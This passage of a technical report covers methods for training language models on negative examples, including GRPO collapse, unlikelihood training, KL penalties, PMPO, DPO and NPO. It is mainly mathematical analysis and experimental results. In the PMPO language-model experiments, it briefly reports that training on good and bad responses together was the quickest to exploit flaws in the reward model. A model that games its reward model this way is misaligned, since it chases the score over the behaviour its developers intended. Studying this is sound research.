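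*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traced the problem through to collapse in models trained to use a search tool. After step 80, incorrect responses were consistently less likely than correct ones, which would ordinarily count as success. But because the force is 1 − p, the unlikely incorrect responses had an outsized effect on the gradient, and correct responses to the same question became less likely too because they resembled the incorrect ones. The paper calls this loop a death spiral.

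*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO and defines a per-token score that can be used to identify harmful tokens before the update.

### A warning in the importance ratios

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how old data can be before it harms training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 1,024 updates at a time on responses from a frozen earlier version. GRPO's clipping limits each token's importance ratio. Training with the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 was stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy, while training with limits of 0 and 5 improved quickly and then collapsed.

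Before the collapse, the average importance ratio on tokens from below-average responses dropped sharply, whereas in stable runs it stayed close to 1. A low ratio means the policy has almost stopped producing a token it used to produce. For example, a token that had probability 0.5 when the model wrote it and has 0.00005 now has a ratio of 0.0001, the threshold Tian and colleagues chose for a trigger.

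Ignoring the trigger tokens did not stop training from collapsing. Keeping the triggers and ignoring the other tokens after the first trigger in the same response made training stable.

This happens because GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. A trigger with a ratio of 0.0001 therefore has almost no effect. The next token may have a ratio of 1, because the old and current policies give it the same probability after the trigger, and its gradient is then not scaled down at all. But the current policy is at least 10,000 times less likely than the old one to reach that position through the trigger, unless the tokens before the trigger have become more likely. Training is therefore updating continuations of text that the policy now rarely generates.

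Tian and colleagues' method drops the whole response if any trigger appears in it. For their main maths model, this removed 15% of tokens in the first of four stages and less than 0.4% in each later one. When they refreshed the data every four updates, it removed none. The threshold matters, but it doesn't need to be precise. Average accuracy was 48.0% at 0.0001 and 47.6% at 0.000001, but 45.2% at 0.1, where the rule also discarded useful examples. Old data carries other dangers besides over-suppressed negatives. With the rule in place but no upper limit on the importance ratio, accuracy was only 43.6%.

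### When most attempts fail

Hard tasks produce many failures and few successes, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, argue that the failures then take over the gradient. They split it into a constructive part from above-average attempts and a destructive part from the rest. If s is the share of above-average attempts, A⁺ their average advantage and A⁻ the average advantage of the others, the two parts have weights s·A⁺ and (1 − s)·|A⁻|. For the constructive part to dominate, the successes need an extra multiplier larger than

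(1 − s)|A⁻| / (s·A⁺).

This assumes that successes and failures have gradients of similar size. Shi and colleagues put the required multiplier at about 1.2 to 3.0 in practice, and use 3.

That estimate doesn't fit the way GRPO computes advantages. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, the two weights are equal (λ = 1) and the formula gives exactly 1. With two successes in a group of eight, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so both sides total 3.46 in magnitude. Clipping and differences in response length can upset this balance, but a large number of failures alone doesn't. The simple objective already has no optimum at λ = 1, so training can be unstable even when failures don't outweigh successes. In their experiments, raising the weight of successes did improve plain GRPO from 0.720 to 0.807 on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks.

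They also predict that entropy will rise. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and is zero when one choice is certain. They expect the probability removed from a likely error to spread across the vocabulary unless training on successes shifts it towards them. They call this "entropy collapse", although *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes nearly the opposite, a collapse into low entropy as probability removed from errors moves to the dominant option.

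Entropy can rise and then fall in the same run. If the 0.70 token in the earlier example is the negative and training repeats the step five times, entropy goes from 0.83 to 0.96, 1.06, 1.00, 0.71 and 0.39. It rises while the error is common and the distribution is evening out. Once the error is rare, further training against it concentrates the remaining probability on one other token, which ends with 90% of the total. Fresh samples would rarely contain the error by then, so the fall in entropy is mainly a risk with old data. The curves in Shi and colleagues' stability analysis don't include entropy, so we can't tell from them which phase the collapsing run was in.

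Those curves do show other signs of the collapse. In the GRPO run on ALFWorld, the gradient norm (the overall size of the update before scaling) spiked above 400 around step 190. After step 200, the KL divergence from the starting model passed 10, and clipping affected up to 30% of the update. Reward had levelled off at about 0.4.

### What to monitor

The training loss and the gap between good and bad examples can both keep improving during a collapse, so neither is much use as a warning. The measurements below need a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, each with good and bad replies.

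| Measurement | Healthy run | Before or during collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of held-out positives | rises or holds steady | falls while the gap to the negatives still widens |
| Log-probability of negatives | falls, then levels off | keeps falling at a steady or increasing rate; importance ratios approach zero |
| Entropy | changes slowly | falls quickly if the negatives were unlikely; may rise first if they were common |
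| Gradient norm | noisy, but within its usual range | spikes far above that range |
| Rate of malformed output | close to the starting rate | more repetition, missing endings and answers that a program can't read |

A fall in the first row should be compared with a positive-only run before anyone acts on it, to show how much of the fall the negative term is causing. Ren and Sutherland found that even in ordinary positive-only training, rephrasings of good responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Recording the log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens at the same positions also helps. If those tokens quickly become more likely while the good replies become less likely, this is the squeezing effect. If the good replies become less likely without that rise, the probability may have moved to harmless rewordings, and reading some samples will usually show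 whether it has.

For the second row, an average can hide a few extreme cases, so it helps to also count the tokens in negative examples whose importance ratio is below 0.0001. This requires saving each token's probability when the model generates the response. If the negatives came from people or an unknown model, the policy's probabilities at the start of training can be used instead.

Gradient norm and malformed output give less warning. In Shi and colleagues' run, the gradient norm spiked only about ten steps before the KL divergence passed 10, and by the time answers stop making sense, the policy is already damaged. Faster runs also need more frequent checks. Tian and colleagues evaluated accuracy every 200 updates, which would be too infrequent for the unlearning experiments described earlier, where gradient ascent performed best at the sixth step.

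One stable run is weak evidence that a setting is safe. Shi and colleagues varied how often GRPO refreshed the policy that generates its data. Training on ALFWorld collapsed with a refresh every 10 steps but not with one every 20, even though refreshing less often meant training on older data.

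## Unlikelihood training as a bounded penalty

Monitoring catches a collapse only after it has begun, so a negative term whose push fades as the unwanted behaviour becomes rare is safer. The unlikelihood loss does this with a small change to the formula. Welleck and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to stop language models repeating themselves.

### The loss and its lower limit

At each position in a training text, the true next token is the positive example. The negative examples are other tokens that the model should avoid at that position, which Welleck and colleagues call negative candidates. The loss to minimise is

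L = −log π(true token) − λ Σ log(1 − π(c)),

where the sum runs over the candidates c. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. The penalty −log(1 − p) on a candidate with probability p is 2.30 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, neither term can be negative, so L never falls below zero, whatever λ is. Gradient ascent on negatives minimises log p instead, which has no lower limit.

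Bounding the penalty gives the objective an optimum in cases where the simple objective has none. Take the earlier example of three actions with p+ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p− = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). At λ = 0.5, the simple objective lowers the third action's log-probability without limit. With the unlikelihood penalty, the best policy is about (0.62, 0.29, 0.09). The loss is also convex in the probabilities, so a policy with a separate logit for every action has no local minimum worse than the global one.

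That optimum is very close to the positive-only policy, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The simple objective cuts the third action's probability to 0.044 with λ = 0.1, while unlikelihood needs a λ of about 5 to do the same. So the right weight for one negative term can't be inferred from a weight that worked with the other.

### The push on the unwanted token

The difference comes from one factor in the gradient. Raising a token's logit changes its probability p at the rate p(1 − p). The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and multiplying the two gives p. For log p the derivative is 1/p, which gives the force of 1 − p described earlier. These are the forces with which each method pushes the unwanted token's logit down:

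| Probability of the unwanted token | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Unlikelihood, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest against mistakes the model is likely to make and has almost no effect on those it has stopped making. Gradient ascent does the reverse, pushing hardest against mistakes the model has already stopped making.

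Over many steps, unlikelihood training and gradient ascent produce very different probabilities. Suppose there are only two options, equally likely at first, and training takes a thousand steps of size 1 against one of them. Unlikelihood training leaves that option with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Under gradient ascent, the gap between the two logits grows by almost 2 at every step, so the probability ends near e^−2000.

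For a single unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p). The two point in the same direction, so unlikelihood is no better at moving the removed probability to good tokens. The squeezing effect remains, but it is much weaker when the negative is rare. With four tokens at 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and the last one as the negative, one step of gradient ascent raises the most likely token from 0.700 to 0.803, while one step of unlikelihood raises it to 0.701.

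The name "unlikelihood" doesn't reliably identify this loss. The DPO paper used it for the simple, unbounded objective. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* credits Welleck and colleagues for "negative learning", but writes the standard form as plain log-likelihood descent and correctly describes that form as unbounded below. Anyone reading that unlikelihood training failed should therefore check the formula first. As p approaches zero, the negative term approaches zero if the loss is the bounded penalty and minus infinity if it is gradient ascent.

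### What happens to the other tokens

Welleck and colleagues also worked out the gradient of the whole loss. With one negative candidate of probability p, the pushes on the logits are:

- for the true token, 1 − m·π(true token)
- for the negative candidate, −(1 + λ)p
- for any other token i, −m·π(i)

where m = 1 − λp/(1 − p). With λ = 0, m is 1 and these are the pushes of positive-only training.

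The sign of m determines whether training pushes unlabelled tokens up or down. When p is below 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1, m is positive and training pushes these tokens down, though less than positive-only training would. When p is above that threshold, m is negative and training pushes them up in proportion to their current probabilities.

The shop's customer who wants to return a lamp is just past this point, because the invented policy C starts at 0.53. At λ = 1 the push on C is −1.07, and the pushes on B and D are slightly positive, at 0.03 and 0.01. One step of size 1 gives:

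| Reply | Before | After a positive-only step | After a step with the penalty on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the real rule | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B, a useful question | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| C, an invented policy | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| D, off the point | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Reply A gains more probability than it did without the penalty. Almost all of the gain comes from C, and the useful question keeps its share. Negative examples work best in cases like this, where the example is a common mistake and is labelled as a mistake.

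*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) lists an undesired property that appears when the candidate's probability p is above 0.5 and λ = 1. The push on the true token is then greater than 1 and grows as that token becomes more likely, whereas in ordinary likelihood training it weakens. The total push stays below 2, and the excess over 1 disappears once p falls below 0.5.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that with several candidates, the penalty on one may raise the probability of another, and irrelevant tokens can gain too. Suppose two repeated words have probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, the true word has 0.05 and one other word has 0.05. With λ = 1 and a step of size 1, the penalty on the first repeated word raises the other probabilities so much that the second repeated word goes from 0.10 to 0.24. The next step brings it back to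 0.13. The rise is temporary if the model sees the same context again, but that may not happen in a large text corpus.

The penalty never pushes any logit by more than 1, before the weight λ is applied. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) claims that the gradient explodes. It notes that the factor p/(1 − p) is 99 when p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, and concludes that the pushes on the other tokens do too. But that factor multiplies each other token's probability, and those probabilities sum to only 1 − p, so the upward pushes sum to p. The loss itself does become infinite at p = 1, so code has to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when p rounds to 1.

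### Which tokens to penalise

Welleck and colleagues describe two versions of the method. The token-level version runs during ordinary training on human text. Its candidates at each position are all the tokens already in the context, except the true next token. This needs no labels and takes little compute. It discourages wrong repeats, but also common words, because they appear in almost every context.

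The second stage works at the sequence level, on text the model has written. The model is given the first 50 tokens of a training passage and continues for 100 tokens. Every token in an n-gram that occurred earlier in the continuation becomes the single candidate at its position. Each training update is chosen at random, with equal probability, to use either this sequence-level loss or the original loss on human text.

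Despite its name, the sequence-level version penalises one token at a time. Penalising a whole response with −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the full text, would have almost no effect on long responses. For the earlier hundred-token reply, with probability 0.9 for each token, P is 0.000027. The penalty multiplies the gradient-ascent push by P/(1 − P), also about 0.000027, so each token's logit gets a push of about 0.0000027. A per-token penalty would give each of them 0.9, more than 300,000 times as much. The whole-response push is so small because the model would produce those exact words only once in about 38,000 samples, but it might still give nearly the same answer every time, with small changes of wording.

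Per-token penalties are strong enough, but they fall heavily on the wrong tokens. Suppose the invented refund policy promises a refund "within ninety days". The model may have given "ninety" a probability of 0.3, and "days" a probability of 0.98 after "ninety". The false word then gets a push of 0.3, while the harmless one gets 0.98. Commas, word endings and grammatical words tend to have high probabilities, so a penalty proportional to p falls most heavily on them. Penalising repeats partly avoids this because a rule can identify exactly which tokens are at fault, but no such rule exists for a wrong answer to a maths problem.

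*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adapts the penalty to overused words, which are harmless in any one sentence. It scales each token's penalty by how much more often the model uses the word than people do, so words the model doesn't overuse receive no penalty.

### The repetition experiments

The original experiments used a 16-layer Transformer and Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The 43% repetition rate mentioned earlier was measured on validation text with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table gives the corresponding test-set results for runs of four tokens. The other decoding method, beam search, keeps the ten best partial continuations at each step. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means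 the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

| Training | Repeated, greedy | Repeated, beam search | Distinct tokens, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 26.72 |
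| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

The sequence-level stage reduced repetition more in 1,500 updates than the token-level penalty did over a full training run. The paper's headline figure, a 97% reduction in repetition, compares beam search after training with greedy decoding before it. The reduction is 87% when greedy decoding is used both before and after.

The token-level penalty raised perplexity by about 1.3 points, which is unsurprising because many of the candidate tokens it penalizes are harmless. After the sequence-level stage alone, perplexity was slightly lower than the baseline's. That stage started from a model already trained on likelihood and spent half its updates on more likelihood training, so the improvement may not have come from the penalty.

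In a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens the model had written instead of targeting repeats. Greedy repetition on the validation set fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they targeted repeats. Random selection therefore achieved more than half of the reduction that targeting did. A likely reason is that tokens inside a loop have very high probabilities, so a penalty proportional to p affects them most even when tokens are selected at random. Penalising 90% of the tokens left greedy repetition at 43.4%, no better than without the penalty.

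They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained language model from OpenAI, and included a positive-only run on the same articles.

| Model | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 50.6% | 20.75 | 43.0% |
| Likelihood fine-tuning | 46.0% | 15.82 | 46.4% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 4.2% | 18.49 | 44.4% |

The paper reports that unlikelihood training maintained the language model's quality, which is true relative to the original GPT-2. But compared with positive-only fine-tuning, perplexity was 2.67 points worse and accuracy two points lower, although the two runs followed different schedules. Likelihood training on more human text hardly reduced repetition, so positives couldn't easily replace negatives for that purpose.

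In the human evaluation, crowdworkers saw a passage with two continuations and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model trained with both versions to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons. The model trained with only the token-level version won 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. Against two decoding methods that reduce repetition without retraining, the model trained with both versions won 59% and 60% of comparisons, but neither result was statistically significant. Other language researchers, who didn't know which model was which, preferred it more clearly, in 30 of 36 comparisons and 25 of 34. The crowdworker results may also be biased, because the quality check excluded workers who failed to prefer human text to the likelihood model's greedy output, and those who remained may have been unusually bothered by repetition.

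The benefit of unlikelihood training depends on how the model generates text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the likelihood model repeated only 1.5% of four-token runs. The unlikelihood models repeated between 0.03% and 0.4%, which is below the human rate of 0.6%. People repeat names and set phrases for good reasons, so a lower rate than theirs isn't clearly an improvement.

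### Limits that come from resampling

Earlier in 2019, He and Glass used a negative term without a bounded loss in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They took a finished dialogue model, found bad replies it produced, and directly lowered the log-likelihood of each one. They also added ordinary likelihood training on the original data, with a weight of 0.1 or 1. This is what this report calls gradient ascent on negatives, but the model didn't collapse.

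The procedure itself limits the penalty. One of its targets is the dull reply that a model gives whatever the prompt, such as "I don't know". At each step the model answers a prompt, and the reply is used as a negative example only if it makes up more than a set share of the model's recent replies. The updates against a reply therefore stop once it is rare enough, a limit that training on a fixed file of bad replies would not have.

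On Switchboard, a set of transcribed telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37.4% of all replies to 12.4%, compared with 10.0% in human replies, and perplexity was almost unchanged at 42.8. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% reduced the share to 9.8% but raised perplexity to 44.3. Four raters compared 300 pairs of Switchboard replies and preferred the retrained model in 36% of them and the original in 18%, with the rest tied. The method also made the models less likely to produce replies from a list of malicious sentences.

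He and Glass found an especially clear case of harmless tokens being penalised. Every bad reply ends with the end-of-sentence token, so training penalised that token in every negative example, and the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies because it couldn't stop. Removing the penalty from the end token made replies extremely short, but multiplying the penalty by 0.1 worked. In the experiments on malicious sentences, they exempted the end token and six common words, including "you", "are" and "to", from the negative gradient.

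Exempting words doesn't solve every problem. In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) criticise such methods for overlooking rare dull replies and for introducing rare replies that mean nothing. He and Glass had similarly found that the more varied replies were sometimes unrelated to what the other person had said.

Both approaches require someone to say which tokens or replies are bad. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) uses a score for the whole text instead. The reward is 1 minus the share of repeated four-token runs in a continuation. The method subtracts the batch's average reward, then raises the log-likelihood of continuations that scored above average and lowers that of the others. It alternates these reinforcement-learning updates with sequence-level unlikelihood and ordinary likelihood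 training. Lowering the likelihood is again gradient ascent, and the model again writes new continuations for every update.

With the small GPT-2 model and greedy decoding, unlikelihood training alone left 5.6% of runs of tokens repeated, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over five training runs. Adding the reinforcement-learning updates reduced this to between 0.5% and 0.9%, with about the same perplexity. For the medium model, the updates reduced repetition from 2.4% to between 1.1% and 1.3%. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the methods were about equal, at 0.6% to 0.9%. The reinforcement-learning updates therefore help mainly when decoding is greedy or close to it.

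Lagutin and colleagues report three unsuccessful variations of the method. PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithm, made perplexity unstable. Rewarding individual tokens worked less well than giving one reward for the whole continuation. Training on sampled continuations reduced repetition less than training on greedy ones.

### Use in 2026

Unlikelihood training is still used, now more often against reasoning errors than against repetition. Reasoning errors are harder to penalise because most of the tokens in a wrong solution are fine. Two papers from 2026 address this, one by giving the penalty a very small weight and the other by applying it only to selected tokens.

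Mu and colleagues fine-tuned maths models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability, and applied per-token unlikelihood to 50,000 wrong solutions to which it assigned high probability. They set λ to 0.0001 to guard against the explosion they expected. They also trained on the correct solutions alone, which is the relevant baseline here. In the table, the first figure in each cell is average single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts (128 for most benchmarks).

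| Model and stage | Correct solutions only | With unlikelihood on wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning | 26.2 / 69.0 | 25.6 / 69.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 28.4 / 68.2 | 29.0 / 68.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning | 38.8 / 80.6 | 37.0 / 79.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 41.3 / 76.6 | 41.3 / 74.5 |

The negatives made little consistent difference. Mu and colleagues value them mostly for keeping the policy's entropy higher at the start of reinforcement learning, but this hadn't produced a clear gain by the end. Choosing better positives mattered far more. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions gave single-attempt accuracies of 20.2% and 35.7% for the two model sizes, and the selection of correct solutions raised these by 6.0 and 3.1 points without any negative term.

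Their tests of λ also don't suggest that a larger weight would work better. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 26.7% at λ = 0.0001, 15.0% at 0.0003 and 24.8% at 0.0005. This dip and recovery looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weight.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to find the tokens that are at fault. They take a solution written by the model and use a frozen copy of the model to compute each token's probability twice, once given only the problem and once with an added instruction to reason badly, for example carelessly. A token gets a penalty only if the added instruction makes it more likely, in proportion to the increase. If a token's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.55, its weight is 0.25. A comma that has probability 0.97 both times gets no penalty.

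They also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), because they consider the original too harsh on tokens with high probability. The new penalty pushes the logit down with force p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks at 0.125 when p = 2/3 and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This protects punctuation that slips past the first filter, but also protects confident errors, which the original loss pushed down hardest.

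Pei and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on maths problems without using the answers. Compared with the same models before training, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 points for the 4-billion model and 6.0 points for the 8-billion model. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes a KL term that keeps the policy near the frozen copy.

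## Holding the policy near a reference model

Unlikelihood training changes the negative term. Another common remedy keeps the plain negative term but penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The penalty is normally a KL divergence with weight κ. The order of the divergence's two arguments determines whether the penalty bounds the objective.

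KL(π‖reference) averages log(π/reference) over the policy's own choices. An action that the policy stops choosing drops out of this average, so the penalty stays finite. In the earlier three-action example at λ = 0.5, the third action has coefficient −0.20. If the reference is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), KL(π‖reference) is at most log(1/0.3) = 1.20 for any policy, so the penalty is at most 1.20κ. Each hundredfold cut in the third action's probability raises the negative term by another 0.92, so enough cuts outweigh the penalty, however large κ is.

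A large κ can still hide the problem for a while. At κ = 10 the objective has a local maximum near (0.43, 0.30, 0.27), and small steps from the reference lead there. But if a large or noisy step takes the third action's probability below about 0.4%, training starts pushing it down again and continues to do so.

KL(reference‖π) is the average of log(reference/π) over actions sampled from the reference, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any action the reference can produce. It pushes an action's logit up by κ times the reference probability minus the current one. When the third action's probability is one in a million, that push is 0.3κ. With KL(π‖reference), the push is only about 0.000013κ, while the negative examples push the logit down by 0.2.

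### How strong the penalty must be

Apart from a constant, −κ·KL(reference‖π) equals κ times the average of log π over the reference's choices. Adding the penalty therefore just adds κ·reference(a) to each coefficient:

c(a) = p+(a) − λp−(a) + κ·reference(a).

If every coefficient is positive, the objective has an optimum at π*(a) = c(a)/(1 − λ + κ). In the example, the third coefficient is −0.20 + 0.3κ, which is positive only if κ exceeds 0.667.

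| κ | Coefficients | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.30, −0.05) | none |
| 0.667 | (0.817, 0.350, 0) | approached but never reached: (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.633, 0.300, 0.067) |
| 1.25 | (1.05, 0.525, 0.175) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 2 | (1.35, 0.75, 0.40) | (0.540, 0.300, 0.160) |
| 10 | (4.55, 3.15, 2.80) | (0.433, 0.300, 0.267) |

At κ = 1.25, the optimum is exactly the policy we would get by training on only the positive examples with no penalty. Above 1.25, the optimum makes the bad action more likely than that policy does. The useful range of κ in this example is only 0.667 to 1.25, and it depends on how good the reference model already is.

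The condition applies to each situation separately, so the penalty has to cover the prompts where the negatives occur. In their unlearning experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried one baseline that combined gradient ascent with a KL(π‖reference) penalty on the text the model was supposed to keep. The arguments of that KL are in the wrong order to give a bound, and the penalty is computed on the wrong prompts.

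For a bad action that never appears among the positives, κ has to exceed λ·p−(a)/reference(a). This threshold can be very large if the negatives don't come from the reference model. At a position where the only example is an unwanted token, κ must exceed λ divided by the reference's probability for that token, which is 1.1λ for a token at 0.9 but 100λ for one at 0.01. The ratio is much smaller if the reference itself wrote the bad replies. If half of its replies are bad, each bad reply is twice as common in p− as in the reference's output, whatever its length, and κ only has to exceed 2λ. At least with enough samples, this avoids the problem with long replies that made the simple objective fail on nearly all real data. In a finite dataset, however, a long reply usually appears only once, and κ can still be too small for its rarer tokens.

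### Subtracting the bad samples from the reference

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives the same penalty from probabilistic inference. The goal is to find the policy that makes the event "this response is good" most probable. The standard method alternates two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule to find the distribution of the reference's responses given that they are good, which is proportional to reference(y)·P(good | y). The second trains the policy to imitate that distribution. With yes-or-no labels, this is positive-only training on the reference's good samples.

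They add a step that replaces P(good | y) with 1 − P(bad | y). This leaves the distribution unchanged but splits the training objective into an average over everything the reference model produces, minus an average over the bad part.

In the lamp example, about 534 of every 1,000 replies the assistant writes will be C, the invented policy. Imitating the other 466 means maximising the sum of log π over all 1,000 replies minus the sum over the 534. Dividing by 534 turns the subtracted sum into the average of log π over the bad replies, with λ = 1. The sum over all the replies becomes 1.87 times the average of log π over them, which is, up to a constant, the penalty −κ·KL(reference‖π) with κ = 1.87. The resulting policy is the reference with C removed and the other probabilities scaled up to 0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.16 for D. The probability of B, the useful question, roughly doubles without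 anyone labelling it, but so does the probability of D, which is off the point.

So the derivation gives both the order of the KL and its weight, which is 1 divided by the share of bad responses. That share varies by prompt. Abdolmaleki and colleagues simplify by using one constant for all prompts, and combine the two kinds of example as

α × (average of log π over positives) − (1 − α) × (average over negatives) − κ·KL(reference‖π).

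The method is called PMPO, and its paper uses β for κ. Dividing the objective by α gives the usual form, with λ = (1 − α)/α and a penalty weight of κ/α. In the paper's appendix, the brackets are placed so that 1 − α also multiplies the penalty, which halves it at α = 0.5. This matters to anyone copying the paper's settings.

### Training on negatives alone

Most of the experiments sample four actions or responses and label the better two as good and the other two as bad. They compare training on both kinds (α = 0.5, κ = 0.5), on good examples alone (α = 1, κ = 0) and on bad examples alone (α = 0, κ = 2). When half the samples are bad, the derivation gives exactly κ = 2 for the last case.

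All three versions found the optimum of standard test functions and learned to control simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, including making a humanoid stand, walk and run. In the control tasks, a separate network trained alongside the policy scored the actions. Training on negatives alone did well with the penalty and collapsed quickly without it. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues varied κ from 0 to 2, training on negatives alone needed κ above 1, and training on both needed κ above 0.5 to perform best on every task. With positives alone, κ made little difference.

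These working values are lower than the test requires. An action that always ranks in the bottom half has p− equal to twice its reference probability, so the combined objective has an optimum only if κ is above 1, but the default is 0.5. The default probably works anyway because the reference is updated periodically and new samples come from it. Once the policy has mostly dropped a bad action, that action rarely appears among the negatives.

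Negative examples helped most in a simulated task where a robot arm stacked coloured shapes using camera images. The data were 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them poor. A value function trained on all of them labelled individual steps in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad. Plain imitation of all 140,000 episodes served as the KL penalty, since computing the penalty requires only the average of log π over the recorded behaviour.

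| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Imitate only the steps labelled good | 27 |
| Imitate everything, with extra weight on the good steps | 26 |
| Imitate everything, push away from the bad steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The jump from 27 to 93 is impressive, but the positive-only run had good steps from only 40,000 episodes. The value function was also trained on the other 100,000, so it could presumably have been used to label good steps in those too, but the comparison includes no positive-only run with those steps added. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong and that the effect may be weaker in more natural settings.

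In the language-model experiments, Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, was trained for about 4,000 steps on half a million chat prompts, with a reward model ranking four responses to each. Training on both good and bad responses raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and was competitive with DPO. It was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and partway through training the policy's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, began to drop. Training on bad responses alone again required a strong enough penalty for moving away from the reference model, with κ above 1 − α.

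The way the KL penalty is computed matters in these runs. A language model has too many possible responses to average over, so the runs sample responses from the reference model and compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. This also keeps up the probability of tokens that the sample doesn't contain. The need for a good KL estimate is an acknowledged limitation of the method.

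### DPO constrains only a difference

DPO also uses a reference, but inside the loss. Let r⁺ be the policy's probability for the preferred response divided by the reference's, and r⁻ the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β(log r⁺ − log r⁻)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and β is a temperature. The loss depends only on the gap log r⁺ − log r⁻, so the reference holds neither response in place, which is what allows likelihood displacement.

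*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* splits DPO's gradient into likelihood training on the preferred response and gradient ascent on the rejected one, with a single weight shared by both. For each pair, DPO is therefore the simple objective at λ = 1, with a step size that shrinks as the gap grows. The step size shrinks slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.01 only when the gap is about 46. By then, the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one has fallen by a factor of about 10²⁰.

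Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives the gap a finite target. In the form that Abdolmaleki and colleagues analyse, it minimises β × gap² − gap, so the best gap is 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1. They show that, on pairs sampled from the reference, the squared term measures the variance of the log-ratios, whereas KL(reference‖π) measures their average. If the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fall 5 below their reference values, the gap is zero, so IPO's squared penalty for that pair is also zero.

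DPO-Positive addresses displacement more directly by subtracting a penalty, μ·max(0, −log r⁺), from the gap, where μ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero unless the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. In the earlier example, the preferred response's log-probability fell from −2 to −5 and the rejected one's from −2 to −10, giving a gap of 5 under plain DPO. With μ = 5, DPO-Positive changes this to 5 − 15 = −10, which is worse than the 0 it would be if training had changed nothing. This discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 10, the result is 9 − 5 = 4, so the loss still improves. The penalty also doesn't stop the rejected response's log-probability from falling indefinitely.

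### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite route and removed the preferred response from DPO, because in unlearning there often isn't one. With r for the unwanted response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, their Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

It can't go below zero, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

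2r^β / (1 + r^β).

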